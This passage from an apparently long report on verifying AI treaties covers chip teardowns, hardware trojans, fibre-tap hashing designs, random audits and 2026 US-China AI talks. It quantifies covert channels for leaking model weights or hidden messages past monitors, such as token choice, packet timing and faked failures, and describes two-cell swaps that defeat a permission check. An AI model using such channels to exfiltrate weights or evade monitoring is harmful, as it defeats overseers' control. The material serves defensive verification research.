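The last two models produced more mismatches even without an attack, which made an attacker's changes harder to detect. At 0.03 bits per token, stealing a trillion one-byte weights would take about 260 trillion tokens. But the 250 undetected answers from Qwen3-30B-A3B, at roughly 280 tokens each, could have carried about 2,100 bits, enough for eight cryptographic keys. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues accept that their method doesn't protect small secrets.

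They also tested the 2025 detector, which raised a false alarm on nearly every stream of honest traffic. This comparison is harsh because they set it to raise an alarm at the first "dangerous" token, whereas Rinberg and colleagues had let the operator choose the rule for combining tokens. Even a false-flag rate of 0.01 percent per token would produce about seven false flags in 250 answers of that length.

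Under an AI treaty, the attacker who knows the seed is probably the more relevant one, because a guarantee processor, or firmware that the inspector has approved, could probably read the seed. The host could prevent this by choosing the tokens on a separate machine, but the inspector would then have to check that machine as well.

### What each defence costs the inspector

The host can check the answers itself with little loss to the inspector, whereas most other defences restrict what the inspector can see or do.

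Short reports in a fixed format leave little room for hidden data, but, like the single lamp on a warhead barrier, they do not give the inspector enough detail to explain an anomaly. The host can store the full records for the inspector to ask about later, though the inspector then depends on the host not to lose or alter them.

Rounding the figures hides the host's capacity and schedule. If a host with 10,000 H100s reported their use to the nearest 10 percent of capacity, up to 5 percent of capacity could go unreported. That is about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations a month, enough for a hidden training run of 10²⁵ operations over eight months.

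Delaying the reports also protects the host's schedule and makes timing signals harder to use. But 10,000 chips working at full speed could finish a run of 10²⁵ operations in about 12 days, so with a month's delay the inspector would learn of the run only after the host had the model.

If the host must approve every firmware update, it can delay the repair of a loophole that it is exploiting. The parties could agree on a fixed review period with an exception for urgent repairs, but a hostile inspector would then have a reason to call its update urgent.

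The host can also insist on a copy of everything the inspector's equipment sends out. The copies would reveal what the equipment had detected, and a cheating host could learn which violations it misses.

Placing the evaluation machine with a neutral party addresses the physical attacks more directly. *Attestable Audit* recommends a third party with no incentive to attack either side, and suggests cloud companies because they tightly control their data centres. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes a way to show that a workload ran on a machine managed by a particular trusted organisation, so that a key extracted from a machine elsewhere would be useless. Both ideas suit companies that trust the same cloud provider. In a treaty between the United States and China, the largest providers would come from one side or the other, and the inspector would lose direct control over the machine it relied on.

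No technical limit can stop an inspector from remembering a description of a training method they have read. Cankaya suggests that the host require inspection teams from diverse backgrounds whose members watch one another. Such teams would probably take longer to agree on what they had seen, and could more easily include someone loyal to the host.

The parties would also need a way to handle suspected leaks. If the host monitored 1,000 servers separately, even a 1 percent limit on false alarms would allow up to ten false alarms, and each could look like an accusation of theft against the inspector. Cankaya recommends finding the usual causes of false alarms in advance and agreeing on a series of steps, each requiring more disclosure than the last, that ends with a judgement of error or malice. Those steps could require the inspector to open its equipment and software to the host's experts,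 who might learn how to deceive the equipment.

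## Which warhead methods carry over to AI chips and which do not

Designers of warhead instruments could decide how simple to make them, how many to build and when to switch them on. Inspectors under an AI agreement would have much less choice, because the chips they need to trust are the ones the host uses to train and run its models.

| | Warhead instruments | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Number | One AVNG, fewer than 24 sets of Sandia's New START detector | Millions |
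| Parts to check | 4,237 transistors in the Apple IIe's processor, about 500 components in the MIT circuit | 80 billion transistors in an H100 |
| Time in use | Minutes to hours for each item | Day and night for years, in the host's building |
| What the parties check | An object that stays the same | Software that the host can change at any time |
| Value to the host outside inspections | None | Its main production equipment |

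### Baker's case for optimism

Mauricio Baker, who later led the work on the six-layer scheme, argued in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) that the nuclear record is encouraging. The paper reviews how governments verified treaties on proliferation, on American and Soviet or Russian weapons, and on nuclear tests. In each group, the strongest system had no known major failure, although few states are known to have seriously tried to cheat it. Weaker systems did fail, as when Iraq nearly built a nuclear weapon through a secret programme in buildings next to those the IAEA was inspecting.

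States objected to nuclear inspections for reasons including secrecy, cost and legal authority, and Baker expects similar complaints about AI. He argues that governments have already accepted comparable burdens. Nearly all states told the IAEA where their civil nuclear facilities were, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their missile bases were. Under New START, hosts put soft covers over re-entry vehicles so that inspectors could count them without seeing their technical features. Each of the strongest verification systems grew out of a weaker one, so a modest first agreement on AI could lead to a stricter one.

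Baker calls his conclusion "qualified optimism" because it depends on two preparations. Governments would have to set up an initial inspection system that they can easily extend, and researchers would have to develop private, secure and affordable ways of checking the hardware. Most of the authentication and certification dilemma lies in the second task. None of the treaties Baker reviewed used an information barrier on secret measurements, and he finds no obvious nuclear counterpart to verifying software or computer hardware. His precedents are therefore good evidence that rivals will let inspectors into sensitive places, but weak evidence that they can learn to trust the same electronics.

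### Examining a specimen

START's 30-day examination of a specimen detector worked because the detector was simple and rarely changed. New START made examination even easier by limiting what the software could do.

Specimens of AI chips are easier to get, since a state can buy them on the open market, but they are hard to examine. To check every transistor of an H100 in 30 days, the host's experts would have to examine about 31,000 a second. They would also have to start again every year or two, when designers release a new generation.

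A short list of permitted functions would not work either. An AI chip has to run any program its owner writes, and operators want to diagnose and update it remotely. The experts would therefore have to judge what each function could do if an adversary controlled it. Buying anonymously, as Tolk recommends for detector parts, would help with a few specimens, but nobody can buy 100,000 chips anonymously, so a supplier could send clean chips to the open market and altered ones to a particular data centre.

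### Designing the device together

Joint design worked for the AVNG partly because the parties had fixed the three attributes in advance. Even so, almost eight years passed between the contract and the demonstration. An AI chip designed at that pace would be several generations out of date before anyone could use it. The parties could more realistically design a small guarantee processor together and attach it to commercial chips, if the connection stayed the same from one chip generation to the next.

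Aarne and Petrie note that commercial designers usually compromise on security testing in their hurry to release new chips, and that buyers are poorly equipped to notice. An open, unhurried joint project might therefore produce a more secure processor than the market does, which would help with both authentication and certification.

Aarne and Petrie also describe an arrangement that needs less cooperation, in which each bloc builds the tamper-proof enclosures for the other bloc's chips. Each bloc would want to make its enclosures as strong as possible, because the other bloc would be trying to open them. Under a similar START rule, the inspector provided the containers that protected the stored detectors. Aarne and Petrie think this arrangement could work for enclosures but not for guarantee processors, because a deliberate flaw in the licensing function might let one bloc restrict the other's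 chips.

### Choosing chips at random

Random selection needs duplicates, which are expensive for an instrument the size of a room but plentiful for chips. The odds of catching an alteration depend on the share of chips the host has altered. If that share is f and an examination always recognises an altered chip, the number of chips needed for a 90 percent chance of finding at least one is about

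n = 2.3 / f.

Baker assumes that a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips and, very pessimistically, that the world has 2.5 billion suitable chips. Inspectors would then have to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 chips a year. For comparison, he reports that the IAEA checked 25,000 seals a year and estimates that its inspectors examined about 140,000 other items. If the world had four million suitable chips, inspectors would have to examine between about 90 and 920 a year.

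The number of chips to examine is therefore manageable, at least for detecting large violations. The cost depends on whether the examination destroys the chip. The estimate for replacing four million H100s implies a price of $30,000 each, so destroying 920 chips would cost about $28 million. Destroying 58,000 would cost $1.7 billion, more than ten times the IAEA's 2022 verification budget of about $150 million. Inspectors would have to check most chips by other means and take only a few apart. If someone had altered the design at the factory, the change would probably be in every chip from that production line, so taking apart one or two might be enough, provided the experts could recognise the alteration.

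### What electron microscopes have found

Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023) describes one of the few public tests of this question. Endres Puschner and colleagues had the design files and finished samples of four chips, one from each of the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre manufacturing generations, of which 28 is the most recent. The team prepared the chips chemically and mechanically and took several thousand electron microscope images of their lowest layers. Software then compared the images with the design files, one standard cell at a time. A standard cell is a ready-made block of transistors that performs a simple logical operation.

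The researchers could not alter finished chips, so one of them made 40 small changes to the design files instead. The others then looked for mismatches between the chips and the files, without knowing what the changes were or where, and found 37. All three misses were on the 28 nm chip. The software also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells. The researchers expected a cleaner room, a specialised microscope and better software to improve the results.

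Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same images in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* to test whether better pictures would be enough. They combined 50 examples of each cell type, which removed most of the noise, and recorded the positions of its vias, the vertical contacts that show up as bright dots. They then compared cells of equal width that perform different functions, since an attacker could swap these without disturbing the rest of the layout. The similarity score is the share of vias that line up, so 12 of 16 gives 0.75, and a score of 1 means the two patterns are identical.

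| Process | Changes missed in 2023 | Pairs with identical via patterns | Average similarity of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 0 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 65 nm | 0 | 0 (highest score 0.97) | 0.37 |
| 40 nm | 0 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 28 nm | 3 | 5 | 0.50 |

Most of the look-alike cells have opposite functions. For example, some inverters and buffers at 28 nm have the same via pattern, although an inverter turns a 1 into a 0 and a buffer leaves it unchanged. Sharper images of the same kind would not tell them apart. Techniques that reveal the impurities in the silicon might, but Dorschel and colleagues expect them to be costly and hard to apply to a whole chip.

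They also showed that an attacker would have to change very little. In a complete 28 nm design of a small processor called Ibex, swapping two cells made the circuit that checks a program's permissions approve every request. At 65 nm, it took three swaps. They did not manufacture either chip.

Some of the results favor inspectors. Dorschel and colleagues' own method found every change in the 2023 test, including the three the first team had missed, so an attacker has to choose the cells carefully. The Ibex alteration is also always active, so ordinary software could expose it. A hidden switch that waits for a trigger would need many more swaps.

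Designers can also exclude look-alike cells from a chip. When the researchers barred the nine types of these cells from the 28 nm design, the chip's area, timing and power use each worsened by less than 0.05 percent. An attacker could still insert the cells, but they would no longer resemble anything in the approved design. This works only if done before manufacture, so it cannot protect the millions of chips already in use.

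Both teams, however, assumed that the design file was trustworthy and that an attacker would only swap cells. Under an AI treaty, one side's company may have written the design file, and comparing the chip with the file cannot reveal a back door present in both. Leading AI chips also use much finer processes than 28 nm. Dorschel and colleagues predict that look-alike cells will become more common as sizes shrink, although they examined only one 28 nm library.

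False alarms could also overwhelm the experts. If a tenth of an H100's transistors are in standard cells of eight transistors each, the chip has a billion such cells, and the 2023 error rate would produce about 330,000 false alarms per chip.

Designers could instead try to leave attackers no room for changes. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest at 7 nm in which four teams, totaling 23 designers, strengthened chip layouts while three experts attacked them. Even the best layouts still had some weaknesses the attackers could exploit. The contest took place before manufacture and did not test imaging, but it suggests that inspectors of modern chips cannot rely on prevention alone.

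### Simple or old electronics

The Apple IIe barrier could run on a simple processor because comparing a spectrum with a template is a small calculation. No simple processor could train a large AI model, so the host's main chips will remain complicated whatever the treaty requires.

The part that does the verification can be much simpler. Ansari describes a proposal by James Petrie for security blocks that would count down an allowance of computation. Each block would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, about ten times as many as the 6502, and experts could plausibly check all of them. A chip could hold 10,000 blocks in less than 1 percent of an H100's area, and having so many copies would make it harder for an attacker to disable them all. But the blocks would be spread across the chip with no protective enclosure, and they would depend on the surrounding circuits for accurate information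 about the work being done. Experts would still have to check those connections in the full design.

The age of an AI chip offers less reassurance than that of the 6502, whose designers could not have anticipated a warhead inspection. An AI chip already in service is likewise unlikely to contain a switch tailored to a future treaty, but it could contain a general back door for remote access, which would be useful to an intelligence agency with or without a treaty. A firmware update could also add the tailored switch later.

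### A yes-or-no answer

A red or green light protected warhead secrets because inspectors needed only a few answers about each item, whereas thousands of chips might produce answers every day. A single yes-or-no answer each month about a whole data centre would be much safer for the host, but the inspector would learn much less.

Whether a warhead method carries over also depends on the question its yes-or-no light answers. The ratio of plutonium isotopes is a physical property, and a host cannot change it by relabelling the container. Some questions about AI are almost as clear, such as whether a chip has performed more than an agreed number of operations. Others depend on how the host organises its work. Ansari reports that software could recognise AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic with 95 percent accuracy, but nobody had systematically tested it against operators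 who disguise their work. Even with honest operators, 95 percent accuracy would mean about 50 wrong answers for every 1,000 jobs.

Verifying whether a model is dangerous is harder still. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently against objective standards. They find no equivalent for AI that can detect harmful behaviour before it happens. Research on the inner workings of models has not yet produced evidence that all experts would accept. Their objection applies strongly to treaties that restrict what military AI systems may do, but much less to limits on chips or computation.

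### What is easier with computers

Realistic tests of a warhead instrument require plutonium, and the AVNG's four containers of it took years to prepare. To test a chip's record of its work, an inspector needs only a job of known size. A job of 10¹⁸ operations on a public model would take an H100 about 17 minutes. The inspector could run thousands of different jobs, including some that break the rules, and compare the chip's signed records with the correct figures. These tests would put no secrets at risk, so the inspector could see every detail.

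The inspector could also bring test jobs that the host has never seen. MacArthur and colleagues found it difficult to imagine an inspector doing the same with kilograms of plutonium. Varying the jobs would make it harder for a rigged chip to detect a test, but would not reveal a switch that the host activates only when running forbidden work.

Many more people can look for flaws in AI chips than in warhead inspection equipment, as the academic discovery of TEE.fail showed. Aarne and Petrie suggest giving security researchers randomly chosen devices to attack. An American company also has a head start on certification because it already keeps its models on American chips, so an inspection would add a new output to a machine it has accepted. A Chinese company using the same chips would not have this advantage.

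### Which obstacles money can remove

Several of the obstacles are matters of money and time. With enough of both, laboratories could image more chips, designers could avoid look-alike cells, and governments could pay to replace old hardware. However, Ansari argues that hardware controls are practical partly because a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, and that this concentration may weaken before the necessary mechanisms are ready.

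A warhead instrument can stay in a sealed box between inspections, but AI chips stay with the host, which has to run, cool and repair them every day. If 5 percent of the chips in a data centre of 100,000 needed replacing each year, staff would open about 14 servers or enclosures a day, and each opening would be a chance to tamper. Spending more on cameras and guards would not remove this obstacle, because the host would still be the last party to handle the chips.

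The inspector would also have less time to react. The IAEA generally inspects nuclear material every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a state could turn it into a weapon. A large AI cluster could finish a forbidden training run in about 12 days. START allowed a state to suspend nearly all verification while it dispersed its nuclear forces in a crisis. If an AI treaty had a similar exception, a state could finish a forbidden run while verification was suspended.

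Software is another fundamental obstacle, because even a perfect teardown would not reveal what work the chip had done. The host also depends on the chips, so neither party can simply reject doubtful ones. Under New START, the host could impound a suspicious detector with little disruption to itself, but impounding its AI chips would shut down its own business. If the inspector demanded the removal of suspect chips, it would look like an attack on the host's economy.

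## Verification of AI computing without a chip both sides trust (2025–2026)

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would let an inspector monitor the cables connecting the host's AI chips to the outside world, without having to trust the chips. Each side relies only on its own processors, and the two exchange data through parts simple enough for both to examine, mostly glass fibre. Sandia's divided barrier for warheads took a similar approach.

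Cankaya argues that researchers should give low priority to designing a processor that two rival states could both trust. One reason he gives is that nuclear researchers tried for decades and succeeded only with very simple chips. His own design, still a working draft, is meant for existing data centres. He wants it to take weeks or months to install and to cost less than 10 percent, ideally 1 percent, of the price of the hardware it monitors.

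The design assumes that both sides would cheat if they expected to get away with it. This makes defence easier, because an attacker who must stay hidden has to defeat every check each time and cannot use obvious sabotage, such as cutting a cable.

Both sides would have to inspect three kinds of part:

- A fibre splitter copies the light in one fibre into two. The simplest kind consists of two glass cores fused together, which an expert can check under a microscope.
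- A data diode lets light travel in only one direction. The sending end has a laser but no receiver, and the receiving end has a receiver but no laser.
- An enclosure stops anyone from running a connection around the monitored cables.

If inspection under a microscope isn't enough, either side could remove a splitter or diode without warning and take it to a laboratory. Unlike a used warhead detector, a piece of glass has no memory that could carry secrets out.

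### Recording one request

Suppose a customer sends a question to a chatbot. The host's servers that answer it belong to a group of perhaps a few hundred AI chips, which exchanges data with the outside world only through a monitored link.

A network tap, which the inspector would supply and relies on, copies the traffic on this link without taking part in the communication. The tap hashes each group of data packets using circuits that nobody can reprogram, and it treats the customer's question like any other traffic. The host can't rewrite the record later because the inspector already has the hashes.

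The host must ensure that the tap sends out only hashes. A splitter gives the host a copy of the tap's output, which the host compares with hashes it computes from its own copy of the traffic. The tap could still hide a message in the timing or wavelength of its light, so the output passes through a gateway that the host owns. The gateway converts the light to an electrical signal and back, and sends the hashes on in batches or at random times. Since the host could use the gateway to change the hashes, a second splitter returns a copy of the gateway's output to the tap for comparison.

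The host keeps the original traffic, or the means to reproduce it, and records in a manifest what each stretch of hashes contains. The inspector does not have to trust the manifest, because a later check would expose a false entry.

### Checking the request later

At any later time, the inspector can pick hashes at random and send the list through a data diode into a sealed auditing room in the host's building. The host watches the diode through splitters to make sure nothing travels back. The host must then supply the traffic that produced those hashes, the model's weights, and the details that affect rounding, such as the type of chip, the software versions and the number of requests the chip was handling at once.

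The room contains at least three small computer clusters, one trusted by the host, one by the inspector and one by a third party. All three receive the same data through splitters. Each checks the traffic against the hashes, regenerates the answer and tests whether the work followed the agreed rules. The clusters must agree before any result leaves the room, and both sides see the result. If the checks pass, the inspector might receive only the list of hashes it asked about.

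A cluster may need fast AI chips that its owner does not trust. Cankaya proposes putting a small, simple computer in charge of them. This computer would give the chips the question but not the answer the host claims to have sent, so a rigged chip would have to do the calculation instead of copying that answer. A prototype of TrustGuard, an earlier device that checks a processor's results before releasing them, needed only 3,543 lines of hardware code, which suggests that such a supervisor could be small.

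A check can also end without a result:

| What happens | What it could mean |
|---|---|
| The host cannot supply the data, or they do not match the hash | The host has failed the check |
| The new answer differs from the recorded one | The host gave false details or did other work than it declared, or something broke |
| The clusters disagree | One of them is faulty or rigged, so no result leaves and an investigation begins |

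A deliberate fault can signal one bit, so the parties would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate. The host could also block an incriminating result by making its own cluster disagree. The inspector would notice the disagreement and could dispute it, but would have no finding.

### The Secure Gateway Device

Cankaya and colleagues describe the recording equipment in more detail and call it the Secure Gateway Device. It sits between the host's internal network and the point where encryption of outside traffic ends, and it hashes the content of every packet in both directions. Each side records when a hash reaches it, so neither has to trust the other's clock.

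The device does not hash packet headers, which hold addresses and other delivery information, but it rewrites the parts of them that could hide a message. For example, a sender could transmit one bit per request by choosing between port numbers 5000 and 5001, or about 10 megabytes a day at 1,000 requests a second. The device replaces such numbers with random ones. Because either side could hide a message in numbers it chose itself, each commits to a number before either reveals its own, and the device combines the two.

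Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, each containing one token. One answer has 120 tokens and the next has 70. The first hash covers the whole first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. If the inspector challenges that hash, the host submits both questions and answers and notes which tokens the hash covers. The auditing computers rebuild the 150 packets and check that they give the same hash.

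Hashing too little at a time would let the inspector guess the content. A model's vocabulary has about 200,000 tokens, so an inspector could hash every possible one-token packet and look up the match. The longest sequence an inspector could be sure of guessing is about

n = log(H) / log(V),

where H is the number of hashes the inspector can compute and V the number of plausible choices for each token. A specialised chip could compute about 5 × 10²⁰ hashes in a month. That is enough for four tokens if any word can follow any other, or seven if only 1,000 choices are plausible each time. Cankaya and colleagues therefore suggest putting at least ten tokens in each packet, or hashing many packets together.

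They also estimate the load for a data centre with 100,000 chips of the H100's generation:

| Quantity | Upper estimate |
|---|---|
| Output | 200 million tokens a second |
| Outgoing traffic | 40 gigabytes a second |
| Traffic the host would store each year | 1,260 petabytes |
| Hashes the inspector would store each year | 200 petabytes |
| Disks for the host's records | about €22.5 million |

These figures assume that every token travels in its own packet with about 200 bytes of overhead. More efficient data handling could reduce storage by several orders of magnitude. Even the upper estimate is less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data centre.

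Nobody has built the device. A software simulation handled 39 megabits a second, about 8,000 times too slow for the traffic in the table. Other researchers have built equipment that cleans packet headers on 100-gigabit links, and Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a programmable chip costing about $4,000 could compute the hashes fast enough. Speed is therefore probably an engineering problem, but they say the whole arrangement still needs testing and determined attempts to break it.

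The device is meant to stop the host from sending out the results of undeclared work. Some hidden channels would remain:

| Channel | Estimated capacity | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between almost equally likely words | 40 megabits a second from 200,000 chips | Make the calculation exactly repeatable |
| Order of packets from different connections | Potentially very high | Impose a fixed order |
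| Number of packets in each 10-millisecond window | 1.9 kilobits a second on a 100-gigabit link | Fix the number for each connection |
| Faked hardware failures | About 1 kilobit a day | Look for unusual failure rates |

At 40 megabits per second, a one-terabyte model could be leaked in under three days. Repeating the computation exactly would close most of this gap, because the host could no longer blame rounding for a changed word. Cankaya has reproduced the rounding of a small model, Qwen3 4B, in software, but has not made the program efficient. The device also does not stop hidden messages from coming in, since customers can write whatever they like.

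### How much random checks would catch

As with sampling chips, the odds of catching a false record depend on the share of records that are false, not on the size of the data centre. After 3,000 clean checks, the inspector can be 95 percent confident that the share of false records is below about 0.1 percent.

This works well against cheating on a large scale. Cankaya's example is a data centre with 200,000 chips that answers about 17 billion requests a day. With 10,000 clean checks a day, undetected cheating would be limited to 0.03 percent of requests, which is still 5 million. If the host sent 300 forbidden requests, for instance to get help with a weapon, the chance of checking any of them would be about 0.02 percent. Cankaya considers the use of a permitted model for a forbidden purpose the hardest violation to detect. The inspector can recheck stored records with better software, but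 would still need a reason to look at the right ones.

Judging the purpose of a request also produces false alarms. Cankaya suggests AI programs could do the screening. If such a program wrongly flagged one answer in a thousand, 10,000 checks a day would produce ten false alarms. A cheating host would benefit if the inspector got used to dismissing alarms.

Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the auditing room, so that the inspector's computers would never handle the host's secrets. An existing system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds on one AI chip to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-weight model. At that rate, a hundred chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. But these proofs use whole numbers and do not yet reproduce the rounding of AI chips, so the proven answer can differ slightly from the one the host sent.

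### The Glass Perimeter and a shared data centre

A simplified version of Cankaya's design is called "Glass Perimeter" because the boundary between the two sides is made of glass fibre. Either the third party's computer judges disputes, or a team of people examines the data. This would reduce the value of the host's veto, provided both sides accepted the same third party.

The Glass Perimeter also tentatively suggests a way to verify training. Because the thousands of chips that train a model constantly exchange results, repeating part of a run could occupy the whole data centre. In some newer methods, separate "islands" of chips train on their own share of the data and exchange results only occasionally. The inspector might then re-run only one island's work. This would require training to be exactly repeatable and restrict how the host trains its models.

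In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose instead re-running computations that must stay private in one "mutually verified" data centre, whose equipment both sides have checked. They would also install simple verification hardware in each data centre. They think this could make rules on AI development and use in data centres verifiable within a few years of serious effort. This estimate assumes that states will apply the rules even to military and intelligence work.

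A shared centre would be easier to guard than an auditing room in every facility. It would need only enough capacity for the sampled work, so the parties could examine its few machines closely. However, the host would have to send its weights there, at least in encrypted form, and both sides would have to trust the machines that decrypt them. Harack and colleagues consider a neutral location, but both sides would then have to trust the people who ran it. Cankaya's auditing room keeps the data at the host's facility and avoids jointly trusted chips, but it brings the inspector's computers into the host's most sensitive buildings.

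### What each side still has to trust

The splitters largely settle the host's worry about the tap, because the host can check everything the tap sends. They help the inspector much less. The tap spends years in the host's building, and a host that replaced it and copied its signing key could sign hashes of invented traffic. Cankaya therefore assumes that cameras, sensors or guards watch the taps and cables continuously, and suggests using several taps from different suppliers. Unlike the glass that feeds it, a tap also needs a signal processor to turn light into bits, and he notes that securing the supply of such chips takes years even when only one state has to trust them.

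The auditing room is mainly a concern for the host, because the inspector's programmable computers would handle the actual weights there. Cankaya writes that a leak of even a few bits could matter. The room might hold only three racks of equipment, so the host could guard it more strictly than a whole data centre. He has not settled how to install the computers, supply their power or load new programs safely.

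Work that stays inside the monitored group is a problem for the inspector, because a host could run a secret model there and send out only its conclusions. Cankaya thinks keeping hidden traffic below kilobits a second is more realistic than eliminating it. That limit would protect a large model's weights, but the host could still send out a secret model's short report within minutes.

In one proposed defence, the inspector fills the chips' memory with random data, leaving no room for a secret model, then asks for pieces of the data at unpredictable moments. A server's own memory responds in about 0.1 microseconds, another server's memory in one or two, and the fastest disks in about three, so a late reply suggests that the data were stored elsewhere. After this check, the host would have to reload the secret model through the monitored link, where the tap would record it. Filling the memory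 of a whole group takes tens of minutes, and filling its disks takes hours, so the inspector could do this only occasionally. Amodo Design, an engineering firm, has run early experiments with wiping memory this way. Cankaya knows of no test in which such a probe distinguished one server's memory from another's.

Radio signals and power lines could carry data past the taps. Cankaya considers these the fastest such routes and suggests shielding, power filters and jamming. Existing high-security filters are made in small numbers and mostly tested by hand, so they would not suit a large data centre. Jamming also raises the question of who supplies the equipment. If the inspector supplied the jammer, the host would have to make sure that the noise transmitted inside its building contained no message. If the host supplied it, the inspector would have to make sure that it drowned out the host's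 signals.

### What governments had agreed by late 2026

By the end of November 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI but had not agreed to let each other inspect their data centres. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed on new AI safety talks at a Beijing summit in May. In September they announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both official texts, which describe the purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits and do not mention verification.

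On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and of keeping people in control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details. Bessent also said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

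The military understanding is the most specific of these commitments, and it would be among the hardest to verify. Harack and colleagues expect only limited verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons even after five years of serious work, but they think rules on data centres could become verifiable in that time. Either side could use the incident channel to ask about a failed check, but the channel gives neither side a right to examine anything.

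In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent reports that China has ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips while it tries to build its own, and the United States tightened its chip restrictions on 16 November. These developments fit Cankaya's approach, in which each side relies on its own processors, so the two countries do not need to share a supplier.

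VOA reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay on 22 November urging AI researchers to leave the "default path" to superintelligence. Most of the work on taps and re-runs, however, comes from small research groups and firms such as Amodo Design. Cankaya says a shortage of people and the lack of a shared plan are holding the field back, and no one has yet connected the tap, the gateway and the auditing room in a working system.
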